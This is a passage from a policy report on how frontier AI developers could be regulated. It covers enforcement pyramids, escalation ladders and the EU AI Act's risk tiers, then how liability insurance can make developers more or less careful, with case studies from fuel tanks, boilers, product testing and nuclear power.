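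However, the state controls only its own side of the pyramid. An insurer escalates when it expects to pay more claims, which can happen without a developer behaving worse. It might raise everyone's premiums after an accident at one company, or keep covering a reckless developer that has been lucky so far. It also has to find out about breaches. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from public records requests, so an insurer would have to demand copies from the developer. Gunningham himself, writing with Darren Sinclair in 2017, concluded that voluntary measures generally work only in combination with government commands. Third parties therefore probably could not replace a weak state, though they may well add to what it achieves.

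### Clarke's layers of AI regulation

Roger Clarke, an Australian researcher and consultant, has applied this literature to AI. Clarke (2019), in *Regulatory Alternatives for AI*, arranges six forms of control by how formal they are:

1. **Natural controls** are pressures that exist anyway, including competition, bad publicity and the power of insurers and suppliers.
2. **Infrastructural controls** are safeguards in the technology itself, like the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast.
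3. **Organizational self-regulation** covers a company's own codes and principles.
4. **Industry self-regulation** covers codes that companies agree on together.
5. **Meta-regulation and co-regulation** combine public and private rules. Under meta-regulation, the law requires an industry to regulate itself. Under co-regulation, the legislature sets principles and penalties, and all the affected groups negotiate a detailed code that has legal force.
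6. **Formal law** consists of statutes and the agencies that enforce them.

Several of these layers usually apply to a company at the same time, and it doesn't move up them after a breach. A government can also use one layer to strengthen another. For instance, Clarke suggests that making operators of driverless cars strictly liable for harm would lead them to assess risks more carefully. Formal law would then strengthen a natural control, because the operator's own costs would give it a reason to improve safety.

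Clarke thinks that natural controls are insufficient for AI and that self-regulation is rarely effective. He expects formal law to be slow, inflexible and open to lobbying. He prefers co-regulation in which the government can impose a code if negotiations fail, although he admits that successful examples are hard to find. He argued that industry self-regulation would fail because AI companies were often small and short-lived and the industry had no strong structure. That is less true now that a handful of very large companies dominate frontier AI development. They could agree on a code more easily than hundreds of small firms, but they could also more easily write it to suit themselves.

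### Why risk tiers are something different

The European Commission often draws the AI Act's risk categories as a pyramid too, which can cause confusion. A company's category depends on what it makes or how people will use the product. The Act bans a few practices outright, sets heavy requirements for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, requires disclosure for chatbots, and leaves most other systems largely alone. General-purpose models have a separate category for systemic risk. Providers of models in that category must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, *From Principles to Rules*, 2024).

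Risk tiers impose these duties on any developer whose model is powerful enough, even one with a perfect safety record. In an enforcement pyramid, by contrast, good behaviour brings a firm back to the bottom. The two can work together, with the tier determining a developer's duties and the pyramid determining how officials respond when the developer breaks them.

How precisely the law defines those duties affects how easily officials can escalate. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. Governments would oversee developers closely and make the rules more specific as knowledge improves. Broad principles suit the bottom of the pyramid, where officials and developers can work out together what a principle requires, but they make the higher steps harder to use, because a developer facing a large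 fine will argue that nobody had told it what "secure" meant. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles give developers less certainty and cost more to enforce.

### A ladder for a frontier developer

Existing laws and contracts provide many of the steps that a pyramid for frontier AI would need, but nobody has joined them into a single sequence. The illustrative sequence below supposes that a developer skipped a safety test it had promised in its published framework.

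| Step | Who acts | On what evidence | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Persuasion | EU AI Office | Signs that the developer skipped the test | Talks and a voluntary correction | **In force** |
| 2. Formal demand | European Commission | Poor answers in the talks | The developer must provide documents or access to the model | **In force** |
| 3. Audit | Independent auditor | The developer's records and staff | An adverse report | **Enacted** in Illinois, not yet in force |
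| 4. Insurance | Insurer | The adverse report or a serious incident | A higher price, narrower cover or no renewal | **Possible by contract**; a duty to respond to a safety finding is **only proposed** here |
| 5. Fine | California's attorney general or the European Commission | Proof of a breach | A financial penalty | **In force** |
| 6. Court order | California's attorney general, through a court | Proof of unlawful conduct or a public danger | The developer must change its practices | **In force**; California is seeking one against OpenAI |
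| 7. Loss of computing | Cloud provider | An official finding that the breach continues | Restricted service, or none | **Possible by contract** where the terms allow it; a duty to act is **only proposed** |
| 8. Removal | European Commission or US Department of Homeland Security | A serious risk that milder steps have not removed | Withdrawal of the model in the EU, or a shutdown in the US | **In force** in the EU; **only proposed** in the US |

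The state laws and the AI Act provide for civil or administrative penalties against developers but not criminal prosecution, so a prosecutor would have to rely on general criminal law, such as fraud law.

The order of the steps is also debatable, because how severe each one is depends on the developer. Losing insurance could cost much more than a $1 million state fine, but the ladder puts the fine higher because it follows a public finding that the developer broke the law. Losing a cloud provider would devastate a company that rents all its computing but would hardly affect one with its own data centres.

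The biggest weakness is that these parties don't work for the same regulator. If the European Commission fines a developer, California doesn't have to treat that developer as a repeat offender, and an insurer may never see the evidence. A working ladder would need rules for sharing findings and for moving a developer back down. For example, an insurer might promise to restore its old terms after a year of clean audits. Without such a promise, a developer at step 4 would have less reason to improve.

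### Tests of responsive regulation

Few studies test the theory directly. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), which summarizes Jeroen van der Heijden's systematic review, reports that he narrowed over 1,000 journal articles citing the book down to 30.

The study closest to Scholz's game concerns the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law and had a reputation for toughness. *The Fels Effect*, by Parker and Nielsen, reports that the commission's chair, Allan Fels, had used the media aggressively to publicize enforcement against businesses. The article is part of a project in which the two researchers surveyed 999 large Australian businesses in 2004 and 2005.

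In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) examined how businesses perceived each reaction and counter-reaction during an investigation. They tested two versions of responsive regulation theory. In the tit-for-tat version, the regulator gets tougher or softer depending on what the firm does. In the version that draws on restorative justice, the regulator tries to repair harm through dialogue and fair treatment.

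Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that regulators used tit-for-tat. Where regulators did, there was slight evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. The restorative approach had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. These results give the pyramid weak support at best, but they rest on firms' perceptions, and a strategy that regulators rarely use is difficult to test. The study is better evidence that escalation is hard to carry out than that it fails when regulators do carry it out.

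Dutch evidence suggests why regulatory pyramids are hard to apply. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) combined observations, interviews and a survey. Inspectors handled comparable cases in different styles, and obstacles often kept them from using the style that seemed most appropriate. Businesses also tended to experience inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intended. If that happened with AI, a developer might mistake an informal question for the start of a prosecution and have its lawyers answer, which would defeat the purpose of the pyramid's lowest step.

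Braithwaite is more optimistic. His evidence that responsive regulation works includes a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues of research on corporate crime. The review found that combinations of measures deterred corporate offending more consistently than any single measure. This supports having several kinds of control, including private ones, but it doesn't show that a regulator should begin with the mildest and work upwards.

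### When starting at the bottom is too dangerous

Escalation takes time, and some harms can't be undone. The July attack on Hugging Face was over before any authority could have sent OpenAI a warning letter. A more serious accident might leave nobody able to learn from it. Gunningham and Grabosky accepted that, under their own pyramid, a nuclear plant might explode before the regulator had found out how far it needed to escalate.

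Defenders of the pyramid reply that a regulator doesn't always have to start at the bottom. Braithwaite calls starting low a "presumption". Ayres and Braithwaite say that when an offence is too lucrative to deter, the regulator should remove the firm's ability to commit it. For a dangerous AI model, that could mean requiring approval before training or release, or stopping a test as soon as the developer loses control of it.

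This answers the objection in principle, but it requires the regulator to recognize dangerous cases before anything goes wrong. A developer's past conduct does little to predict its first serious failure. Risk tiers help because they identify dangerous projects by their features, although the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger.

Starting high on the pyramid can also leave regulators with less information. Ayres and Braithwaite found that inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders learned more than those who arrived as tough enforcers, often because staff tipped them off. Developers that expect punishment for every incident they report will probably report fewer. A regulator could limit this effect by halting an activity without treating the company as an offender, much as aviation authorities ground an aircraft while they investigate a fault. But authorities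 can be slow to ground an aircraft. Clarke mentions the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed more than 300 people. Authorities around the world grounded it only after the second crash.

*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) makes the broader criticism that the pyramid concentrates too much on whether a firm cooperates. A firm may break a rule because it misunderstands it, because competitors are breaking it too, or because the rule is badly designed, and harsher penalties may fix none of these problems. Regulators also have limited staff, work alongside other agencies, and may find it hard to return to persuasion after they have punished someone. The department responsible for British fisheries enforcement, for example, deployed its staff so inflexibly that it struggled to adjust its inspections. Baldwin and Black want regulators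 to check regularly whether they are detecting breaches, whether their methods work, and whether conditions have changed.

Their criticism applies to California's case against OpenAI. If every major laboratory has the same problem, as the company suggests, even a severe penalty for OpenAI could leave the danger in place at the others. The state would then do better to move up the second pyramid and set a minimum standard for test environments across the industry. If other laboratories already contain their models more securely, OpenAI has a weaker excuse and it makes more sense to escalate against it alone. California would need to inspect those laboratories to find out which is true, but SB 53 gives it no inspectors.

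## How insurance can make a developer more careful, or less

An insurer can inspect an AI laboratory without statutory authority, because a company that wants cover has to answer its questions. But cover can also make the company less careful, since the insurer pays for losses the company would otherwise have borne. Economists call this moral hazard. It tends to be worse in liability insurance, which pays for harm to other people, than in insurance against one's own injuries. This is because a developer doesn't suffer the injuries its model causes to strangers, whereas even a driver with generous medical cover wants to avoid a broken leg.

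### From application to claim

Baker and Swedloff argue in *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (2012) that liability insurers' ordinary tools can work as regulation. Insurers use these tools to limit moral hazard and adverse selection (the tendency of the riskiest applicants to be the keenest to buy cover). Suppose an AI developer wants $500 million of cover against claims from people its models harm.

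The insurer begins with a long application form, which might ask about the developer's models, customers, safety tests and past incidents. It can also verify the answers. In an article for the Cato Institute, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue point out that environmental insurers survey a site before they cover it. An AI insurer could test the developer's model and refuse cover if the developer denied it access. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that stress-testing a live AI system is quite cheap, unlike stress-testing a nuclear plant. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup that would benefit from a larger market, though he finished his research before he joined and the company didn't fund it.

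The insurer bases the premium on what it has learned about the developer. If a careful developer pays less than a careless one, each can compare the discount with the cost of taking more care. Ben-Shahar and Logue liken this to a tax on risky conduct. But the discount has to be large enough to matter. Insurance against errors in technology products and services typically costs between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the policy limit, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). On $500 million of cover, that is $1.5 million to $15 million a year. A 20 per cent discount, which car insurers often give for an antitheft transmitter, would be worth $3 million at most. The developer that skipped a safety test in the earlier example gained $1.3 million, so the discount would outweigh that gain only if the premium exceeded $6.5 million.

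The contract also requires the developer to pay the first part of any loss, the deductible, and the insurer to pay the rest up to a limit. A high deductible gives the developer a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. A developer that expects few accidents loses little by accepting a high deductible, so the insurer can learn something from its choice, though an overconfident developer will choose the same. The developer bears any loss above the limit, or its victims do if it can't pay. Insurers often also cap what they pay for a single mistake. If that cap is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in all.

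An insurer can make a precaution a condition of cover instead of offering a discount for it, which would leave the choice to the developer. Insurers that cover hacking losses now broadly agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication, according to Trout. An AI insurer could require a developer to isolate its test environments from the internet, which would go further than SB 53 does.

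Once a policy starts, the insurer has a strong reason to monitor the developer, because it has already collected the premium and gains from every loss it prevents. Cyber insurers used to rely on annual questionnaires but now scan their customers' systems continuously, partly through partnerships with cloud providers. With similar access to a developer's incident logs, an insurer could learn that the developer had lost control of an AI system, even if nobody was hurt, and demand repairs before a worse incident.

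At renewal, usually after a year, the insurer reviews the claims and can raise the price, add conditions or refuse to renew. Where accidents are frequent, the insurer can soon use claims records to tell careful companies from careless ones, but these records are almost no help in judging the risk of rare disasters. A developer with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten years, and one with half that risk has a 95 per cent chance. So the insurer has to judge the precautions directly. AI also changes a lot in a year, so an insurer would probably want notice of each major new model without waiting for renewal.

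After an accident, the insurer investigates what happened and whether the developer told the truth on its application. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers save money by checking applications thoroughly only when someone makes a claim, and that the threat of losing cover keeps applicants honest. The threat is weaker if a disaster would bankrupt the developer even with insurance, because the developer then has little to lose and a refusal to pay mainly hurts the victims.

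Insurance can also limit what a company learns from an attack. Trout reports that lawyers provided by cyber insurers sometimes stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may reduce the insurer's bill, but it makes the next attack harder to prevent.

### Safety research and lobbying

Insurers can also reduce losses through work outside the insurance contract. They can pay for research into safer technology, as car insurers did with crash tests, or lobby for laws that require it, as they did with airbags. An AI insurer might fund better tests for dangerous capabilities, or methods for controlling AI agents that nobody can fully trust. Trout doubts that it would fund a speculative new way of building AI, because that wouldn't make its current customers' products safer. Lobbying can suit an insurer because a law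 binds its competitors' customers as well as its own, so no company can escape the requirement by switching insurers.

### When a company cannot pay for the harm it causes

A company is judgment-proof if it couldn't pay the full damages it might owe. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and runs a 1 per cent risk each year of an accident that would cause $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would halve the risk. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million a year, so the precaution would be worthwhile for society. But the developer can lose only $20 billion, so its own expected loss would fall from $200 million to $100 million a year, and it won't spend $300 million for that.

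Now suppose that an insurer covers the entire $100 billion and charges a premium equal to the expected loss, ignoring its own costs and profit. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay each year, including the cost of the precaution if the developer takes it.

| Arrangement | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200 million | $400 million | Skips it |
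| Full cover, premium tracks risk | $1 billion | $800 million | Takes it |
| Full cover, flat premium | $1 billion | $1.3 billion | Skips it |

If the premium tracks risk, the precaution cuts it by $500 million. Any discount above $300 million is enough to justify the precaution, so the insurer's estimate doesn't have to be perfect. But the developer wouldn't buy this policy voluntarily, because even with the precaution it would pay $800 million a year to replace an expected cost of $200 million. The government would have to make the insurance compulsory.

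Full cover at a flat premium gives the developer no financial reason to take precautions. Suppose it was already spending $60 million a year on a separate measure, without which the risk would be 1.5 per cent. Before the developer had insurance, that measure cut its expected losses by $100 million a year. Once insured, the developer saves nothing by keeping the measure, so it drops it, and expected harm rises by $500 million a year.

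Even a flat premium makes the developer pay for taking the risk at all. Suppose the dangerous project earns $600 million a year before accident costs. Without insurance, the developer expects to lose only $200 million to accidents, so the project looks profitable even though it does more harm than good. A compulsory premium of $1 billion would end it. Trout similarly argues that premiums based on how widely a company deploys its models will discourage excessive deployment, even when the insurer can't tell which companies are careful.

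A very large deductible would limit the damage from poor pricing. According to Trout, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil would prefer insurance that pays only after a company has exhausted its own assets. Even with a flat premium, the developer in the example would still have its $20 billion at stake and would keep its $60 million measure.

No insurer could cover $100 billion. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. If the developer added that to its own $20 billion, even a premium that tracked risk perfectly would raise its saving from the precaution to only $200 million, which is less than the $300 million the precaution costs. The developer would need $40 billion of cover to break even.

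### The net regulatory effect

Trout's model starts with how careful a company would be without insurance, given everything that already distorts its incentives. Moral hazard then makes the insured company less careful, while the insurer's efforts make it more careful. The net regulatory effect is the harm those efforts prevent minus the harm that moral hazard adds. In the example, it is $500 million a year when the premium tracks risk and minus $500 million when the premium is flat and the developer drops its existing measure. The effect can be positive only when distorted incentives keep the company from taking the right amount of care on its own.

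Whether an insurer takes that opportunity depends partly on its customers. Trout finds that insurers work harder to prevent losses for a few large businesses than for many small ones. Industry insiders told him that policies above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. The type of risk matters too. Insurers often enter a new market by selling limited cover and waiting for claims data, but waiting is too dangerous when a single claim could bankrupt them. They usually refuse such risks and closely study any they do cover.

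Trout expects more from insurers that specialize in one industry, and most from mutuals, which their policyholders own. A mutual's members benefit directly when its safety research reduces losses, and they can put pressure on one another.

Liability law also affects whether an insurer reduces claims by preventing accidents or by helping its customers win lawsuits. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, which courts often judge by the industry's usual practice. An insurer that covered every frontier developer might resist research that raised this standard, since all its customers would then face more claims. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Trout thinks insurance would reduce more harm under strict liability, because lawyers would have less to argue about.

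### What distorts a frontier developer's incentives

Trout argues that frontier developers neglect catastrophic risks partly because they are racing for market share. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a developer gains from fixing that, but few will choose a model because its maker has reduced a remote risk of disaster. As evidence he cites reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research given higher priority. The survey is weaker evidence because it records what experts want, not how companies spend their money.

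Developers would still race to launch first even if their premiums accurately reflected expected accident costs, because the premiums wouldn't reduce the gain from being first. An insurer could do more by requiring the same minimum precautions of every competitor, so that none fell behind by taking them.

Companies underinvest in safety research because they often can't stop rivals from using what they discover. Suppose a new method costs $50 million to develop and would save each of five developers $20 million in expected losses. Together they would save $100 million, but none would pay for it alone. A single insurer that covered all five might pay, because it would receive much of the saving through lower claims. If each developer had a different insurer, no insurer would save enough to fund the method alone.

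A careless AI developer would also bear only part of the damage that its accident did to the industry's reputation. Trout compares AI with nuclear power, where the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 hurt every American operator. Even if all developers have good intentions, the one that most underestimates a danger is likely to be the first to release a dangerous model. A mutual insurer that covered all of them would give each some say over the others' precautions, though they would have to trust it with sensitive information.

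Insurers may also take rare disasters more seriously than startups do. Founders tend to be overconfident, and a young company may never have had a serious accident. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to be 99.5 per cent confident of surviving a year's foreseeable risks. This forces them to plan for disasters but doesn't give them any knowledge of AI. But the overconfident founders who most need an outside check are the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily.

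Insurance would probably do least to curb the risk-taking that expected bailouts encourage. A developer might take more risks if it expected the government to rescue it after a disaster because its technology was vital to the economy or national security. Insurance that covers $20 billion would hardly change that expectation when the loss could be much larger. Trout notes that a disaster might bring harsh regulation instead of a rescue, and developers that expect this have less reason to gamble on a bailout.

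### How judgment-proof developers are in 2026

Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness (being unable to pay the full damages owed) was not the main distortion. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. This is an intuition, but his figures support it for the largest companies. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each have paid an extra $20 billion in damages. Startups were more vulnerable. Damages of that size might have bankrupted Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion, and OpenAI, valued at $300 billion, might have had to raise more money.

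The startups have since become far richer. Anthropic's $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover a $20 billion judgment more than six times. In the example above, a company must have at least $60 billion to lose before the $300 million precaution pays for itself, and Anthropic holds more than twice that. In September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

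But a valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect. It reflects the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe could destroy much of it overnight. Not all of Anthropic's cash is available, either. If the company went bankrupt, cloud providers that have long-term agreements with it might compete with victims for whatever was left.

Some disasters would cost more than any company could pay. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, which Anthropic could now pay. The coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, by an estimate that Trout cites. If a precaution cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion AI accident by half a percentage point, it would be worth $5 billion a year to society but only about $660 million to a company with $131.7 billion to lose. Frontier developers are therefore much less judgment-proof than they were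 in 2025 for disasters in the tens of billions, but they remain judgment-proof for the worst ones, and $20 billion of insurance would barely help.

### Whether competition makes insurers stricter

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that most of what looks like regulation by insurers only limits the moral hazard that insurance itself creates. A deductible, for example, leaves part of the loss uninsured. This can make a company more careful than it would be with full coverage, but not more careful than it would be with no insurance at all.

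They also see obstacles to insurers doing more to reduce risk. Insurers often lack good information about how to make a customer's activity safer. An insurer that pays to find out may not recover the money, because a rival that spent nothing can then offer the safer customer a lower premium. Since insurers compete on price, one that demands expensive precautions also risks losing customers.

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that competition makes insurers better regulators. An insurer that finds a cheap way to reduce risk can require it and still attract customers, because the lower premium more than makes up for the cost. They also compare insurers with governments and courts. Government agencies often inspect only a small sample of what companies do and aren't paid by results, while courts see only the evidence that the parties bring. Insurers pool data from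 many customers, so they may know better than any one customer which precautions are worth the money. Ben-Shahar and Logue concede that the profit motive "is not a panacea".

The disagreement about competition depends partly on how much of the harm the insurance covers. Suppose the law makes the developer with $20 billion buy another $20 billion of cover against the $100 billion accident. A strict insurer requires the $300 million precaution and charges $100 million. The developer's own expected loss is another $100 million, so its total expected cost is $500 million a year. A lax insurer requires no precaution and charges $200 million, and the developer's own expected loss is also $200 million. That total is only $400 million, so the developer chooses the lax insurer. If the precaution cost only $150 million, the strict insurer would be cheaper and would win the business.

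Competition therefore favours precautions that save the developer and its insurer more than they cost, and discourages those that mainly protect victims whom nobody could afford to compensate. A single compulsory insurer could require the $300 million precaution anyway, because the developer could not buy cover elsewhere. A mutual, which Trout prefers, might not, because its members would pay $300 million to save themselves $200 million. They would probably vote against the requirement unless they also feared for the industry's reputation.

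Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument about information applies poorly to frontier AI. Their examples include car and workplace insurance, where insurers have vast numbers of similar customers and frequent claims. There are few frontier developers, their models change within months, and they have no record of catastrophes that an insurer could use to calculate a premium. A developer's engineers probably know far more about its models than any underwriter does. But an insurer that covered several laboratories could compare their precautions, which rivals can't easily do for themselves. For instance, it could find out whether other laboratories contain their test models as poorly as OpenAI suggests.

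## What insurers achieved in other dangerous industries

### Underground fuel tanks

The clearest measurement of how insurance pricing affects accidents comes from American gas stations. In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of cover. Many owners were small businesses, and a bad leak could cost more than a station would ever earn. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail?*, explain that fines and safety mandates worked poorly here because a small firm could escape a fine by going bankrupt and could ignore a mandate when agencies lacked the resources to monitor every firm.

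Station owners complained that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up funds to pay for leaks. An owner typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new fibreglass or decades-old bare steel, and a fuel tax covered the rest. By the mid-1990s claims had bankrupted the funds in Michigan and Illinois. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its stations had to buy private insurance.

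*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this split as a natural experiment, comparing leaks over 14 years in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, whose fund had stayed solvent. The rates below count closed stations as well as open ones, so closing a leaky station lowers the rate.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | Fall |
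|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because owners had to upgrade or close old tanks by a federal deadline in 1998. But Michigan's rate fell further than Illinois's, by an extra 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities, or 23 per cent of Michigan's starting rate. Across about 26,000 facilities and eight years, that difference comes to roughly 3,200 fewer leaks and $400 million less in cleanup costs.

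This estimate assumes that without private insurance, Michigan's rate would have fallen by the same number of leaks per 100 facilities as Illinois's. But Michigan had older tanks and more leaks to begin with, so its rate had more room to fall. If it had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. Private insurance would then account for a yearly reduction of 0.94 leaks per 100 facilities, or just under 2,000 leaks in total, which is still a large effect.

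Private insurers charged more for tanks with features that cause leaks. In 2004 one large insurer's base price ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old single-walled tanks a year early could save about $3,300 in premiums, at an added financing cost of about $2,700. Another insurer refused to cover a typical bare-steel system from 1975 at any price. The state funds could in principle have refused to pay owners who broke the technical rules, but an official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that owners and legislators tended to regard payment as an entitlement.

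About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout and seem to have taken more care. They got rid of old tanks faster than similar stations in the other states. The rest came from stations that eventually closed. The stations that closed in Michigan were more prone to leaks, though the share that closed was no larger than in Illinois.

The study's main weakness is that it rests on one policy change in one state. Yin and colleagues hoped that others would repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds. Private insurance also gives owners a reason to hide leaks, because a leak raises the premium by 10 to 20 per cent. The researchers doubt that many owners hid leaks, since failing to report one risked a fine of $11,000 a day and state inspectors checked for leaks whenever a tank closed.

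The study also compares two kinds of cover and shows that risk-based premiums lead to fewer leaks than a flat fee, much as the earlier example of a $100 billion accident would predict. It doesn't show that insured stations leak less than uninsured ones, which would have to be true for insurance to have a positive net regulatory effect.

### Steam boilers

Insurers were inspecting dangerous machinery long before anyone could measure the results this well. In 1865 a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than 1,100 people, although federal law already required inspections of steamboat boilers. Most factory boilers had no such inspections. The next year, engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

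The company's founders believed that explosions had ordinary causes, such as corrosion and excess pressure, that a trained inspector could find. Its engineers examined a boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards. The company spent more on inspections than on claims, so customers were mostly paying for inspections. It also published accounts of explosions, and insurers' engineers later helped write the national boiler code that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued in 1915.

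Boiler explosions became much rarer in the twentieth century, but it is hard to say how much insurers contributed. Steel and manufacturing improved in the same period. States also began to regulate boilers, notably Massachusetts after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905. Factories that paid for inspections were probably more careful than others anyway. Governments did come to trust insurers' inspections, and many states now accept an insurance inspector's report in place of a visit from their own staff.

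### Product testing and crash tests

Fire insurers faced a similar problem with electricity in the 1890s. Faulty wiring was setting buildings alight, and few local inspectors could judge the new equipment. In 1894 William Merrill, an electrical inspector, opened a small testing laboratory in Chicago with fire insurers' backing. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested products and published lists of those that passed, so insurers and city inspectors could look for a listing instead of testing every lamp and switch. Sharing the cost of a laboratory also reduced the free-riding between insurers that Abraham and Schwarcz describe.

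Manufacturers now pay UL Solutions for tests, certification and follow-up visits to their factories. The company has been listed on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024, and a nonprofit affiliate writes the standards. UL's effect on fires is hard to separate from that of wiring rules and building codes, which improved over the same decades.

Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. The institute crashes new cars into barriers and publishes ratings, but it cannot make manufacturers change anything. In 2012 it introduced a test in which just the front corner of the car hits the barrier. Only three of the first eleven models tested performed acceptably, and manufacturers redesigned their cars to improve their ratings.

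Research by the institute found that drivers of cars with its best rating in an older frontal test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst rating. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect real differences in safety, but weaker evidence of how many lives the institute has saved. Manufacturers might have improved their cars without it, and the federal government has published its own crash ratings since the late 1970s.

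### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers, like any insurer of frontier AI, have to cover accidents that are very rare but could be ruinous. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made this possible by limiting a reactor operator's liability to the public. Private insurers share the risk through American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that offers this cover in the United States. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

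NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, gives the current amounts.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The pool, under a policy the operator buys | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | Operators of all 95 reactors in the scheme, after an accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
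| Surcharge | The same operators | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
| Anything beyond that | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The private companies' liability therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has come to several times that. The money would also arrive slowly. eCFR's *Title 10*, the federal regulations on nuclear energy, limits an operator's payments for a single accident to $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. All 95 reactors would contribute about $2.3 billion a year, so the $15 billion would take more than six years to collect.

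The regulations make it hard for an operator to avoid paying. Every operator has to prove each year that it could pay its share, for instance with a letter of credit. If it fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf and claim its property. The NRC can also suspend or revoke the licence of an operator with inadequate cover, so nuclear operators, unlike AI developers, can't go without insurance.

Operators share the second layer equally per reactor, whoever caused the accident (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If an accident causes $5.25 billion of damage, the pool pays the first $500 million and the operators pay $50 million for each of their reactors. This gives every operator a strong reason to worry about careless operators elsewhere. It does little to punish carelessness, although a careless operator would probably also lose an expensive power station.

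Premiums probably don't do much to make operators careful. The average site paid about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3 per cent of the $500 million limit. A 20 per cent discount would save it $300,000 a year, which is trivial for a business that sells hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity.

Insurers' inspections may matter more. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), specialized engineers from the pool visit plants and share their reports and recommendations with the operators. The pool's monopoly may help, because no rival can win customers by inspecting less. Trout later cited research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

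These inspectors are not the only ones at a nuclear plant, which makes their effect hard to isolate. By 2012 the NRC had around 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services*, call INPO a major factor in the industry's improvement since then. American plants produced less than half their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91 per cent by 2010. This mainly measures reliability, but Taylor and Wolak also point out that the United States has had no major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island.

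Timing suggests that insurers weren't the main cause of improvements in nuclear safety. They had covered reactors for two decades when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and the big changes after it were a stricter NRC and the creation of INPO. The accident cost the insurance pool about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the cover then available. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) presents evidence that nuclear premiums are related to measures of safety. But they would also be related if insurers charged less once others had made the plants safer.

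INPO's power comes partly from the operators' fear of each other's accidents. Taylor and Wolak quote a utility's chief executive who told his peers after Three Mile Island that "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". One more disaster might have closed every plant in the country. According to Trout, INPO once got a utility's two most senior executives dismissed by sending the company's board and the NRC the warnings that the two had ignored. The utility ran Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the NRC had already shut in 1987 after learning that operators were asleep on duty. INPO's pressure and the NRC's reinforced each other, and INPO's letter probably would not have had the same effect on a company whose plant was still earning money.

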